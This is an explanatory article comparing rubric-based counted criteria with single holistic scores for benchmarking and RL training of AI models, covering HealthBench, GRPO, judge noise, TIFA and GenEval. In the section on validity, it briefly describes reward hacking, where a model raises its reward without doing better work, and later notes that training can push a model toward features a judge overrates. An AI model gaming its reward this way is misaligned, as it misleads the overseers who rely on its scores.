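# Counted criteria or a single overall score: which gives steadier signals for evaluating and training AI models

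## What are counted criteria and single scores, and what is a stable signal?

Anyone who compares or trains AI models needs a number that measures the quality of the models' outputs. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring method) rank models by this number, and training algorithms adjust a model to raise it. When a task has one right answer, the number can come from comparing the output with that answer. A picture or a piece of medical advice has many acceptable versions, so the number usually comes from a judge, either a person or another AI model.

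Suppose the prompt is "three red dogs to the left of a bench", and an image generator draws two red dogs and one brown dog to the left of a bench. One judge looks at the whole picture and gives it 6 out of 10. Another judge answers four yes-or-no questions: Is there a bench? Are there exactly three dogs? Are all the dogs red? Are they to the left of the bench? The picture passes three of the four checks, so it scores 0.75.

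The 6 is a *holistic score*, a single number or grade that a judge gives the whole output in one judgement. The 0.75 is a *decomposed score*, which combines separate verdicts on named criteria, questions or errors. A *criterion* is one checkable requirement, and a *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt or task, usually with weights. An unweighted rubric is also called a checklist. The *aggregation* is the rule that turns the verdicts into one number, and somebody has to choose it. The same three passes and one failure give 0.75 if all four checks have equal weight, 0.6 if colour counts double, and zero if a picture must pass every check.

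The list of verdicts shows that the colour was wrong, which the score of 6 alone does not. But no criterion on the list covers a dog with five legs, and a judge scoring the whole picture may well mark it down for that.

### Between one number and many checks

Holistic and decomposed scores are the ends of a range. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes three levels of rubric taken from educational assessment. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement. An analytic rubric grades several dimensions separately, so the dog picture might get 10 for objects, 6 for colour and 10 for layout. In an atomic rubric, every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

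There is also the matter of who does the adding up. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained language models on rubric scores in medicine and science, and they distinguish two procedures. In *explicit aggregation* the judge checks each criterion separately and a fixed formula combines the verdicts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. In *implicit aggregation* the judge reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional" beside the items, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. From the outside this looks just like a holistic score. Gunjal and colleagues also ran a comparison in which the judge gave a rating on the same 1–10 scale with no rubric at all, and nothing in a bare "7" would tell the two apart.

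A holistic judge may get some guidance too. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) tell theirs that a score of 0.8 or above means a strong result and a score below 0.2 means a failure. Their preferred method falls somewhere between a single overall score and counted criteria. They instruct the judge to count errors internally on five aspects of a picture, such as colour and lighting, and to return only a score for each aspect, which they then average. Nobody can check the counts because the judge doesn't report them. So a finding that "counting" beats "a single score" means little unless the reader knows which two methods the experimenters compared.

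### HealthBench, the standard example for text

The best-known decomposed score for text is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote the criteria. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model checks each criterion in a separate call and returns a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues therefore class HealthBench as atomic.

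*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a scoring protocol in which each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never zero. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for every criterion the reply meets, including penalties, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a conversation about chest pain has three criteria: "tells the user to call an ambulance" (10 points), "asks how long the pain has lasted" (5) and "gives a drug dose without asking about allergies" (−6). A reply that meets only the first and third earns 10 − 6 = 4 points out of a possible 15, or 0.27. A reply scores below zero if its penalties outweigh its positive points. The benchmark's final score is the average over all conversations, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

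*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a median of 12 criteria per conversation, with a range from 2 to 48, for 3,474 of the conversations. About three in ten of those criteria describe content to avoid. Because the rubrics vary so much in length, one changed verdict can move the score far more in a conversation with few criteria than in one with many. Flathers and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all used the benchmark in the documents that accompany their models.

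### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the *reward*, and the algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely. Any of the scores above can serve as the reward. Both Gunjal and colleagues and Ikezogwo and colleagues used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It draws several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the standard of comparison. For output $i$ in a group of $G$, the *advantage* is

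$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO reinforces outputs with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one.

Suppose four pictures of the dogs score 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 on the checklist. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the judge had added 0.1 to every score, the advantages would be the same, because subtracting the mean removes anything the whole group shares.

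Random error within the group, however, can be magnified. If the judge gives three of four equally good pictures a 0.6 and the fourth, by chance, a 0.7, the standard deviation is tiny. Dividing by it gives the fourth picture an advantage of +1.73, more than the flawless picture earned in the previous example. If all four get a 0.6, the group provides no training signal. The standard deviation is then zero, so *OR Else* (2026) sets a small minimum for the divisor. GRPO and its variants differ in how sensitive they are to random error. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the standard deviation as a measure of disagreement within the group, and notes that the Dr. GRPO variant omits the division.

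### Four things that "stable" can mean

Writers on this subject use the word "stable" for several properties, and a score can have one of them without the rest.

*Repeatability* is how little a score changes when the same judge looks at the same output again. The repeatability of AI judges varies widely. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, fifty times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and 56% did on the worst question. A judge gave the same verdict all fifty times on roughly three questions in ten. Yagubyan deliberately picked close pairs, so this is a stress test. Still, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports similar results on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, where the steadiest judge gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

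Averaging over many items hides much of this noise. For the German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026), ten repeat runs of one judge on 200 items per task gave average scores with 95% confidence intervals only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, although neighbouring models in the ranking often differed by no more than that. Within a GRPO group, however, each output's advantage depends on its own score, so the noise can average out only over many updates, if at all.

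*Inter-rater agreement* is how much different judges agree on the same outputs. Yagubyan's two models agreed on 76% of questions, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges can also agree on how models rank but differ in strictness. Flathers and colleagues had judges from three companies grade 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations from HealthBench. The judges put the models in almost the same order (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.926 and 0.947), but Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524 and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 0.045 below it. If such an offset is uniform, it doesn't affect a ranking or GRPO, but it would matter to a hospital that required a minimum score of 0.55. Gunjal and colleagues describe a related property when they call rubric rewards stable "across judge sizes", meaning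 that small judge models fell less far behind large ones when they used a rubric.

Stability can also mean that a score keeps agreeing with human judgement as models improve. *GenEval*, a 2023 benchmark for image generators, checks pictures with an object detector and other fixed vision models. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the original benchmark's scores with human verdicts on eight generators of different ages. For two early ones, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, the gap was about three points or less. For the much newer Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the GenEval score was 75.4 and the human score was 93.1. Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift*, a fixed benchmark's loss of agreement with human judgement as the models it tests get better. Repeatability doesn't prevent drift, because the pictures change even when the scoring method stays the same.

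People who train models often use "stable" in another sense, to mean that the reward climbs steadily over the run, without wild swings or falling back. Ikezogwo and colleagues use the word this way when they contrast a reward that shows "smooth, monotonic improvement" with one that regresses early. Smoothness depends partly on the judge, but also on the learning rate and the group size.

### Validity

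These properties differ from *validity*, which is how well a score tracks the quality people care about. A judge who gives every picture a 5 is perfectly repeatable, and two such judges agree perfectly, but their scores don't distinguish better pictures from worse ones.

Real judges can give highly repeatable scores that have poor validity. In Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small language models scored 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average rating of nine people, and LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average. The judges had a written rubric with five aspects but returned one number, so validity was poor under implicit aggregation even with a rubric.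 The experiment shows that high repeatability and poor validity can occur together, but it used small judges and answers from GPT-2, a very weak model by present standards, so we shouldn't expect the same correlations from a frontier judge.

Benchmark drift is closer to validity than the other senses of stability, because it is measured against human judgement. But a benchmark is constant as long as the gap between its scores and human verdicts stays the same size, so one that is twenty points off every year still counts as constant. Smooth training is even weaker evidence of validity, because the curve shows only the reward itself. The curve can be smooth even when the model is *reward hacking*, which means raising its reward without doing better work.

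### The claim

Ikezogwo and colleagues' paper, posted in March 2026 and revised in July, is about virtual try-on, which means generating pictures of a person wearing a chosen garment. In the related-work section, they write that GenEval and TIFA show that breaking quality into countable criteria "yields more stable signals than holistic scores", and they present their method as extending this principle from evaluation to training rewards. TIFA, another 2023 method for scoring images, uses a language model to break the prompt into questions, which a second model answers by looking at the picture.

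The paper does not specify which kind of stability it means. It probably means repeatability, because it elsewhere objects that a judge making an open-ended list of errors will give near-identical pictures different counts. Supporting the claim in that sense would require scoring the same pictures many times, both with a checklist and with an overall grade. CLIPScore, an older metric that measures the similarity of picture and caption, is a fixed computation that returns the same number every time, so a checklist could at best match its repeatability. A checklist could improve on repeatability only when compared with a judge whose scores involve chance, such as a person or a language model that samples its answers.

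Testing a claim about agreement would require several judges to score the same pictures using both counted criteria and a single score, while testing one about constancy would require generators released well after the benchmarks. The sentence is unlikely to be about smooth training, because Ikezogwo and colleagues treat the step from evaluation to training as their own addition.

Their experiments section cites the same two works for a different claim, that counting structured violations "correlates well with human quality judgments". This claim is about validity, and it could be true even if the claim about stability were false.

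## Why might many small checks be less noisy than one score?

The statistical argument for counted criteria is that averaging reduces noise. A judge that checks ten things will get some wrong, but the mistakes may partly cancel, so the total should be steadier than any one verdict. How much steadier depends on how often the judge errs and whether its mistakes tend to occur together.

### The arithmetic of averaging

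Suppose a judge gives $M$ verdicts on an output, and let the error of a verdict be the difference between it and the right answer. Each error has variance $s^2$, and any two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ ordered pairs, each with covariance $rs^2$. Averaging divides the sum by $M$, which divides its variance by $M^2$:

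$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{Ms^2 + M(M-1)\,rs^2}{M^2} = \frac{s^2\,(1 + (M-1)r)}{M}$$

This is $s^2/M$ when errors are independent ($r = 0$) and $s^2$ when they always occur together ($r = 1$), in which case ten verdicts are no better than one.

If ten yes-or-no verdicts each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the error variance of one verdict is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so its standard deviation is 0.30. The average of all ten has a standard deviation of about 0.095 if the errors are independent, but about 0.18 if the correlation $r$ between each pair of errors is 0.3. Adding more checks with the same correlation hardly helps, because the standard deviation can't fall below about 0.16. Wrong verdicts also narrow the range of average scores. An output that meets every criterion scores 0.9 on average and one that meets none scores 0.1, so meeting one more criterion raises the expected score by 0.08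 instead of 0.1.

The *effective number* of verdicts is how many independent verdicts would give the same precision. It equals $M/(1+(M-1)r)$, or 2.7 in the example with $r = 0.3$. Unequal weights also reduce it. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) gives the effective number of independent criteria as $W^2/\sum_j w_j^2$, where $W$ is the total weight. If one criterion is worth 10 points and nine others are worth 1 point each, the effective number is 3.3. A long rubric with one dominant item therefore averages out much less noise than an equally weighted rubric of the same length.

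Bhattarai and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer decomposed scoring to a single holistic call, provided the errors are at least partly independent. But the formula compares an average of several verdicts with one of those verdicts, not with a holistic score. A holistic judge that is typically off by one point in ten has a standard deviation of 0.10. That is about the same as for the average of ten independent checks with a 10% error rate, and far lower than for ten such checks whose errors have a correlation of 0.3.

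Real holistic judges may be near that figure. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judge models rated each response ten times, and at least 20% of ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score. If exactly 20% differed, always by one point on a five-point scale, the standard deviation would be 0.11 of the range. This estimate includes only the variation between repeated ratings, so any mistake the judge makes every time would be additional error.

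Instead of averaging the verdicts, an evaluator could count an output as correct only if it passes all ten checks. If each check errs independently 10% of the time, a perfect output passes with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so this rule rejects most perfect outputs. It is better at rejecting bad ones, since an output that should fail exactly one check passes only about 4% of the time. Correlated errors make a perfect output more likely to pass under this rule. If all ten verdicts went wrong together, it would pass 90% of the time.

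### How often are the verdicts wrong?

The 10% in the example is too high for repeat noise, which is the variation between verdicts on the same response and criterion, and too low for another kind of error. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, collected three verdicts on every combination of response and criterion. On average, 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority of the three. If the three verdicts are independent, that percentage equals the variance of a single verdict. A checklist like this is therefore very repeatable, because the repeat noise has a standard deviation of about 0.11 for one check and 0.036 for the average of ten independent ones.

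Agreement with people is much lower. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three fast, low-priced language models with human graders. The models agreed with the graders on 76–79% of criteria for chemistry answers and 70–80% for HealthBench replies. At an error rate of 25%, the average of ten checks has a standard deviation of 0.14 if the checks are independent and 0.26 if they are correlated at $r = 0.3$. Some of the disagreement surely comes from mistakes by the human graders. But *Autorubric* (2026) compared two models without using human labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict in 78.5% of 2,793 cases. If the two models err independently and equally often, each must be wrong about 12% of the time. If they share mistakes, the error rate is higher, because a shared mistake counts as agreement.

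### Do the errors come together?

Averaging ten overall scores from the same judge reduces only the error that changes from call to call, and a judge that makes a mistake about an answer will often make it again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94–0.97 within juries of copies of one Qwen3 model, and of 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, ten votes from the Qwen3 jury are worth barely more than one independent vote, and ten from a MiniMax jury are worth about 1.4.

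In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 Brazilian school essays at least three times each. Nine of them met the study's standard of self-consistency with a single call. But even after averaging three calls, the models' typical distance from the human score was between 165 and 243 points out of 1,000.

Using different judges helps more, but less than the number of judges suggests, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 independent votes for a panel of ten. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer,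 compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

Separate criteria look more promising because the judge answers a different question for each one. A judge that miscounts the dogs in a picture has no obvious reason to also misjudge the position of the bench. How much separate criteria reduce noise depends on the correlation between one judge's errors on different criteria for the same output, and the studies of juries and panels don't measure that correlation.

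One reason to expect some correlation is the *halo effect*, the tendency of human graders who like an essay overall to mark it up on every dimension. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), GPT-3.5's scores for different aspects of the same text correlated more strongly with one another than human scores did. The comparison with human scores matters because a high correlation alone is weak evidence of a halo effect. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations between 0.45 and 0.74 among five rubric criteria, but this may only mean that good reports tend to be good in several ways. Estimating $r$ requires first removing the effect of the work's real quality.

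Sunkavalli tried to measure how strongly a judge's deviations on the five criteria were correlated, after using a statistical model to allow for each essay's quality, each judge's strictness and each criterion's difficulty. The correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The judges had graded all five criteria in a single call. When six of the cheaper judges graded each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. By the formula, the five criteria were then equivalent to 3.0 independent ones, up from 2.2.

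This is the most direct estimate here of the correlation that the argument depends on, and it makes 0.3 a reasonable guess for a judge that fills in a whole rubric at once. But the separate-call test was exploratory and covered 125 essays, and the judges gave graded marks instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The estimate also depends heavily on how one fits the statistical model: estimates for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one version and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another. Humans show halo too. When Sunkavalli compared models and trained people on the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters.

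*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) also supports separate calls, finding that models tended to agree better with human graders when they scored each criterion separately. The usual objection is that separate calls cost more, since a ten-item rubric needs ten requests per output. Bhattarai and colleagues had their judge score all the criteria in one call, the kind of setup for which they derived the formula, and did not measure the judge's reliability. The formula's assumption of independent noise is shakiest in that setup.

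Yazdani and colleagues obtained a separate verdict on each criterion, then estimated each response's overall quality from its verdicts. This estimate explained 73–85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Most of the remaining dependence was between criteria with similar wording. Asking both "Is the picture sharp?" and "Is the picture in focus?" is close to counting one check twice, so splitting a criterion into near-copies lengthens the checklist without adding much information.

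Halo could still be large despite this result, because the model estimated quality from the same verdicts. If the judge passed a response on every criterion because it liked the response, the model would count that liking as quality. Ruling this out would require an independent measure of quality, such as careful human labels for every criterion.

### What the noise does to a GRPO update

The outputs in a GRPO group are often close in quality. Suppose half of them truly meet eight of ten criteria and the other half meet nine. The standard deviation of true quality is then 0.05. Add independent judge noise of 0.095, and the share of the reward variance that comes from noise is

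$$\frac{0.095^2}{0.095^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.78$$

So about 78% of the variation that GRPO turns into advantages is unrelated to quality. The share is the same for the difference between two outputs, because the noise and quality variances both double. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't reduce the share, because it rescales noise and quality equally. Accounting for the squeezed scale raises the share to about 85%.

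The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With $r = 0.3$, noise makes up 93% of the variance. For a holistic judge with an error of 0.10, the share is 80%, almost the same as for the ten independent checks. If the only error is the small repeat noise that Yazdani and colleagues measured, the share drops to about a third. The calculation also assumes that each output has its own errors, because an error shared by the whole group would cancel out.

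Random scoring errors may average out over many updates, but if scores are consistently too high for outputs with a particular feature, such as a confident tone, training will push the model towards that feature.

A long rubric may contain few checks that separate the outputs in a group. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, between 52% and 80% of criteria got the same verdict for every output in the group, depending on the dataset and the model. For example, if every picture has a bench, checking for a bench doesn't help compare them. A ten-item rubric may therefore rank the outputs on only two to five items, and a single wrong verdict on one of those can change the order.

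### Partial credit and ties

Even without averaging out errors, a count can distinguish between outputs that would all fail a pass-or-fail test. Early in training, most outputs miss at least one criterion. If a group of four meets 3, 5, 5 and 7 of ten criteria, a pass-or-fail reward gives every output zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. A count puts the four in a useful order. Bhattarai and colleagues call this resolution. If criterion $j$ can take $k_j$ different values, the judge can produce up to $k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_M$ patterns of verdicts, compared with two for a pass-or-fail test.

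The argument that many checks allow finer distinctions is strong against a pass-or-fail reward but weaker than it looks against a holistic rating. Ten yes-or-no checks have 1,024 possible patterns but only eleven possible totals if the weights are equal, and a rating from 1 to 10 already has ten levels. Short rubrics allow even fewer scores, with at most four for a HealthBench conversation that has two criteria.

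Judges don't use the whole scale, which is the better argument against holistic ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* describes scores bunched near the top. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the better of two responses a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time, and InternLM2.5 20B did so 16.9% of the time. Many of the other pairs were ties. A checklist can separate such responses if they differ on something it mentions.

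Adding up points also creates ties, because a response that misses an easy criterion gets the same total as one that misses a hard criterion if the weights are equal. Yazdani and colleagues instead estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from poor ones, as designers of school tests do. They then find the level of quality that best explains a response's whole pattern of verdicts. This left 2–58% fewer tied pairs than adding up points, across twelve combinations of dataset and model.

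Fewer ties are an improvement only if the new ranking is correct. When two outputs are equally good, they should tie, but a finer score may separate them by a chance difference that GRPO then magnifies. Partial credit therefore needs verdicts accurate enough that a difference of one check reflects a difference in quality. Bhattarai and colleagues trained only with a rubric reward, so they don't show that partial credit beats a holistic reward in training.

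### One criterion within an overall comparison

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, give a third argument, about judges that compare two outputs and choose the better one. In their model, output A is better than output B on criterion $m$ by some amount $\Delta_m$. A judge who looks only at that criterion prefers A with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta_m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is the judge's sensitivity. A holistic judge adds up the differences on all $K$ criteria, with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ that sum to 1. The probability of choosing A is then

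$$p_{\text{hol}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha_m\Delta_m + Z_m)\big)$$

where $Z_m$ is the combined effect of the other criteria.

Suppose there are ten equally weighted criteria, and two outputs differ only in originality, with $\beta\Delta_m = 1$. A judge of originality alone picks the more original output 73% of the time, while a holistic judge picks it 52% of the time. Motwani and colleagues call this loss "criterion dilution" and express it as Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a verdict allows one to estimate $\Delta_m$. When neither comparison is lopsided, the holistic verdict carries about $\alpha_m^2$ times as much information as the separate one, or a hundredth as much with ten equal criteria.

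This argument depends heavily on assuming that both judges are equally sensitive and that the holistic judge uses fixed weights. Two pictures that are identical except for the colour of one dog would be hard for the holistic judge in this model to compare, but a real judge might well focus on the dog because nothing else differs. The analysis also treats $Z_m$ as fixed. This simplification instead favours the holistic judge, because someone who sees only the final choice cannot tell which criterion caused it.

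The comparison is also between ten judgements and one. A training algorithm usually needs a single reward, so it adds the ten verdicts together. The total contains about a tenth as much information about originality as the originality verdict alone. That is still ten times as much as one holistic comparison contains, but in the same model, ten *independent* holistic comparisons would provide just as much.

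So because of dilution, separate criteria summed into one score have no advantage per judgement over repeated overall comparisons, unless the criteria's errors are less correlated. The high correlations within juries of identical models suggest that they often are, but none of these studies measured both correlations for the same judge and the same outputs. Motwani and colleagues limit the dilution in their reward by introducing criteria one at a time, giving the newest half of the total weight and dividing the other half equally among the earlier ones.

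## How do TIFA and GenEval score an image, and what did they show?

Ikezogwo and colleagues cite two works, TIFA and GenEval, for their claim about stability. Both measure faithfulness, or how well an image matches its prompt, and not how beautiful it is. Both papers tested their methods against CLIPScore, a popular automatic measure of faithfulness in 2023 that gives one number for the whole image.

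### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed the metric for captioning, where the picture is fixed and a model writes the text. Researchers on image generation use it the other way round, with a fixed text and a generated picture. It relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that learned from 400 million pictures and captions on the web. One network converts the picture into a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of 512 numbers, and the other converts the text into a vector $\mathbf{c}$ of the same length. CLIP's training makes the vectors of matching pictures and captions point in similar directions, so the score uses the cosine of the angle between them:

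$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}),\, 0)$$

Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4. The factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75.

CLIPScore is fairly good at detecting a wrong object. When Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions that differed in one noun, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle", it gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *TIFA* that CLIPScore is unreliable because CLIP is poor at counting and at composition (matching properties and relations to the right objects).

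### How TIFA turns a prompt into a score

TIFA first uses a language model, GPT-3, to list the objects, actions, qualities, numbers and relations in the prompt. GPT-3 puts each of these elements into one of twelve categories, such as colour or counting, and writes up to two questions about it. One is a question whose answer is "yes" if the picture is faithful, and the other is a multiple-choice question whose answer is the element itself. For "a photo of three dogs", the element "three" leads to "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with choices from 1 to 4.

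A second language model, UnifiedQA, then answers the questions from the text prompt alone. It answers each question twice, once with the answer choices and once without them. TIFA keeps the question only if the multiple-choice answer matches GPT-3's and the free-form answer has mostly the same words as GPT-3's (a word-level F1 score above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match). When Hu and colleagues had people check 1,000 of the remaining questions, they found only seven unreasonable.

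Finally, a VQA model answers the questions by looking at the picture. For a picture with $N$ questions, the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones:

$$\text{TIFA score} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_N}{N}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the VQA model gives the expected answer to question $i$ and 0 if it doesn't.

One of Hu and colleagues' examples is "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean." GPT-3 finds six elements (dog, ocean, wet, beach, standing, next to) and writes twelve questions, some of which the filter removes. Two of the questions have the same wording, "What type of place is this?", but one expects the answer "ocean" and the other "beach". If the filter removes only those two, ten questions remain.

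If the picture is perfect but the VQA model wrongly answers "in" when asked whether the dog is "next to" or "in" the ocean, the score is 9/10, or 0.9. If the picture shows a dry dog, it should fail both "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?", for a score of 0.8. Asking about wetness twice therefore limits the effect of a single VQA error. But the filter also changes the weights, so in this example wetness counts twice and the beach once, though nobody decided that wetness matters more.

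The TIFA benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. About half the prompts are captions of real photographs, and the rest come from earlier test sets for image generators. Each prompt has 6.3 questions on average, so one changed answer typically moves a picture's score by about 0.16.

### TIFA's agreement with human ratings

To test TIFA, Hu and colleagues collected one picture from each of five generators for each of 160 prompts, 800 pictures in all. Twenty graduate students rated the pictures for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, with two ratings per picture. TIFA's Spearman rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. This correlation is 1 when two measures put the pictures in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Among metrics that have a model caption the picture and then compare the caption's words with the prompt,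 the best, METEOR, reached 0.34.

The 0.60 correlation is for mPLUG, the best of five VQA models. The other four had correlations between 0.49 and 0.56, still well above CLIPScore's. Hu and colleagues also had people answer 1,029 of the questions for 126 pictures, and the VQA models matched the human answers 76.1% to 84.5% of the time. The more accurate a VQA model was, the higher its TIFA scores correlated with the human ratings, and this held for all five models. This is good evidence that more accurate answers to the questions make for a better total score.

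However, the students who rated the pictures were told to count how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, and to treat everything about a missing object as missing too. A picture with one error among six elements should get a 4, and one with more than half its elements wrong should get a 2. Students could give a different score if this one didn't reflect how they would rank the pictures. Because the human standard was still largely a count of wrong elements, TIFA, which also counts them, had an advantage over CLIPScore. We can't tell from this result how well TIFA would match people who rate a picture by overall impression.

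### The Davidsonian Scene Graph

TIFA's questions overlap, and some make no sense when an object is missing. Suppose the wet-dog prompt produces a picture of an empty beach by the ocean. Eight of the ten questions involve the dog, so the picture should score 0.2. But a VQA model may answer that there is no dog and then answer "yes" when asked whether the dog is wet. If it answers only the two questions about whether there is a dog correctly, and answers the other six as if there were one, the picture scores 0.8, as much as the picture of a dry dog.

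*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023), by Cho, Hu (TIFA's lead author) and colleagues, tried to solve both problems. The method is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired it. A language model breaks the prompt into the smallest facts that can be true or false, writes a yes-or-no question for each, and records which questions depend on which. If the answer to "Is there a dog?" is no, "Is the dog wet?" automatically counts as no.

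For the wet dog, such a list might have seven questions: whether there is a dog, a beach and an ocean, and whether the dog is wet, standing, on the beach and next to the ocean. The empty beach now scores 2/7, or 0.29, and the dry dog scores 6/7, or 0.86. Cho and colleagues also tried leaving out the dependent questions instead of marking them as failed. The empty beach would then pass two of the three remaining questions and score 0.67, which seems too generous for a picture without its main subject.

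The new questions overlap much less than TIFA's. Experts who examined the questions for 30 prompts judged 97.5% of the new questions to be unique, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's. They also found that 96.5% of the new questions asked about only one fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's.

Cho and colleagues also collected new human ratings for TIFA's 160 prompts and five generators, and TIFA matched these less closely. Its correlation with the new ratings was 0.35 with a VQA model called mPLUG-large, 0.43 with PaLI and 0.46 with Instruct-BLIP. CLIPScore's correlation also fell, to 0.28, but METEOR's was 0.38, higher than TIFA's with mPLUG-large. TIFA's lead over CLIPScore shrank from 0.27 with mPLUG in the original study to 0.08 with mPLUG-large. It's hard to say how much of the drop is due to the raters, because Cho and colleagues cite a later paper for mPLUG-large and may have used a different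 model. But taken alone, the original correlations of 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore probably overstate TIFA's advantage.

With the new questions, the correlation rose to 0.46 for mPLUG-large and 0.57 for PaLI, but fell slightly to 0.44 for Instruct-BLIP. The dependency rule had almost no effect on these correlations. PaLI's was 0.571 with the rule and 0.570 without it. But on individual questions, the rule raised PaLI's agreement with people from 65.2% to 73.8%. Some of that gain may be because Cho and colleagues had asked annotators to mark questions about missing objects as invalid.

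Even with better questions, the VQA models were unreliable on some topics. PaLI's answers matched people's on 83.6% of questions about colour, 67.4% about counts and 13.7% about written text in the picture. It almost always answered "yes" to a question about text if the picture contained any text. This bias is consistent, so averaging over more such questions wouldn't remove it. PaLI's scores were also too high overall. It gave three generators average scores of 80–84%, compared with 59–66% from people, although it ranked them in roughly the same order.

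### How GenEval checks a picture

*GenEval* uses simpler prompts and no question-writing model. Its 553 prompts follow six templates: one object, two objects, a number of objects, an object with a colour, two objects with a relative position, and two objects with different colours. The objects come from 80 everyday categories, such as dogs and benches. An object detector called Mask2Former draws a box around each object it finds and marks the pixels that belong to it. Fixed rules then check four kinds of requirement:

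- **Co-occurrence.** The detector must find every object in the prompt with a confidence above 0.3. Extra objects are allowed, so a picture of three books and two laptops passes "a photo of a book and a laptop".
- **Count.** The number of detected objects must be exactly right. The confidence threshold here is 0.9, because the detector tends to draw too many boxes when a picture has several objects of the same type.
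- **Position.** The rule compares the centres of the boxes and requires a minimum distance. Object B is to the right of object A only if $x_B > x_A + 0.1(w_A + w_B)$, where $x$ is the horizontal position of the centre and $w$ is the width of the box. If a dog is 100 pixels wide and a bench 300, the bench's centre must be more than 40 pixels to the right of the dog's.
- **Colour.** The program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to choose the best match from ten colours.

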